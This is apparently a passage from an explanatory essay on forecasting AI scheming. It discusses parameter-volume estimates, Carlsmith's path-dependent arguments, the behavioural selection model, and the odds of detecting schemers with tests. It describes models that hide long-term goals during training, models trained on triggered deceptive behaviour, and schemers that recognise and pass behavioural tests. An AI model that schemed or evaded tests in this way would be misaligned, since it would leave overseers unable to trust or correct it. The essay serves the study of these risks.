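Researchers have measured volumes for toy functions, small classifiers and a small language model, but not for goals. The closest case to a hidden bad behaviour is the poisoned image classifier, which ended with a smaller local volume than the normal network. Scherlis and Belrose hope their method can eventually help detect scheming, but they haven't tried using it for that. Precision would be a serious problem. Their estimate for a language model with 31 million parameters was about 1.2 billion bits. If two such models' volumes differed by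 a factor of 2^100, the difference would be only 100 bits, so detecting it would require an error below one part in ten million. Even then, the comparison would cover only two particular networks, whereas the argument depends on the volume of all schemers combined.

The optimiser may also weaken the link between volume and outcome. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that methods such as Adam partly undo the advantage of functions with large volumes by adjusting the step size for each parameter. In the 2021 experiments, optimisers differed only modestly, but the task was an easy one with two classes.

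Researchers also can't estimate how often scheming arises by counting past cases because, as *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) points out, they have so far studied it in models built to show it. Some of these models learned from demonstrations of deceptive behaviour that a trigger sets off. Experiments on them can show whether safety training removes a deceptive policy, but not how often ordinary training would create one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, rates the development of undesirable long-term goals as anywhere from "very unlikely to plausible", depending partly on the inductive bias. That range seems about right given the current evidence.

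### Arguments that depend on the path

Carlsmith also objected that Belrose and Pope had left out two arguments from his report, both of which depend on the path training takes. In one, a model develops by chance a long-term goal that goes along with high reward, perhaps before it understands that it is in training. Once it understands, the goal gives it a reason to perform well, so training stops correcting the goal. In the other, the model already understands training, but its goals fit the reward imperfectly. Giving it almost any long-term goal would then improve its performance, and gradient descent might reach such a goal sooner than the intended one.

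These arguments are about the order of events in a run, so the volume of schemers in parameter space can't settle them. Carlsmith's best guess is that a direct comparison of finished models favours non-schemers, because schemers spend effort on extra reasoning. He therefore thinks a schemer is most likely to arise when a model acquires a schemer's goal early in training and gets stuck with it. Stronger evidence for the sampling account should make him less worried, even though the counting argument also assumes that the path of training matters little.

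The training path is harder to ignore in reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own actions. The posterior conditions on a fixed training set S, but in reinforcement learning the data depends on what the model tries, so two runs with the same tasks and different seeds can learn from different data. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) notes that many models probably finish training without ever trying some kinds of cheating that would have earned reward.

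That post combines an implicit prior over motivations with how strongly training reinforces the behaviour each motivation produces, much as Bayes' rule would. Within the prior, counting the possible motivations favours schemers over models that seek reward, while speed favours reward-seekers because their reasoning is simpler. The habits a model picks up from human text may favour neither. The post recommends treating a forecast as a draw from the resulting posterior instead of picking the motivation that training reinforces most. A commenter objected that counting means nothing without a discussion of the neural network prior, and the overfitting example shows the same thing.

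### A future model and an existing one

A forecast should use a distribution over training runs, because the run that will produce the model hasn't happened yet. But a 25% chance of scheming can mean two things. Each run might independently have a 25% chance of producing a schemer, or there might be a 25% chance that the training method produces one almost every time. If a company trains ten models, the chance of at least one schemer is about 94% in the first case (1 − 0.75^10) and about 25% in the second. In the second case, we also learn much more about the other models by examining one. Much of the disagreement between Carlsmith and his critics is about which inductive bias real training has, so their estimates reflect uncertainty about the distribution as well as variation between runs.

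Even an accurate distribution over trained models might not forecast what they do later. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the 2025 post, warns that a model's motivations could change through reflection, or through exchanges with other models after deployment.

If engineers discover that a trained model schemes, a high forecast probability of scheming makes the discovery unsurprising. They would still need the history of the training run to learn how the goal arose, and the model's mechanism to learn how the goal affects its actions. The follow-up stresses that different motivations can produce the same behaviour in training and very different behaviour in deployment, so engineers can't identify the motivation from good behaviour in training.

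The forecast still matters for an existing model when evidence about it is weak. Suppose that 25% of such models scheme, and that a behavioural test passes 99% of non-schemers and 80% of schemers, because most schemers recognise the test. A model that passes still has about a 21% chance of being a schemer. If a test of the model's internal workings passed the same share of non-schemers but only 1% of schemers, a pass would lower the chance to about 0.3%.
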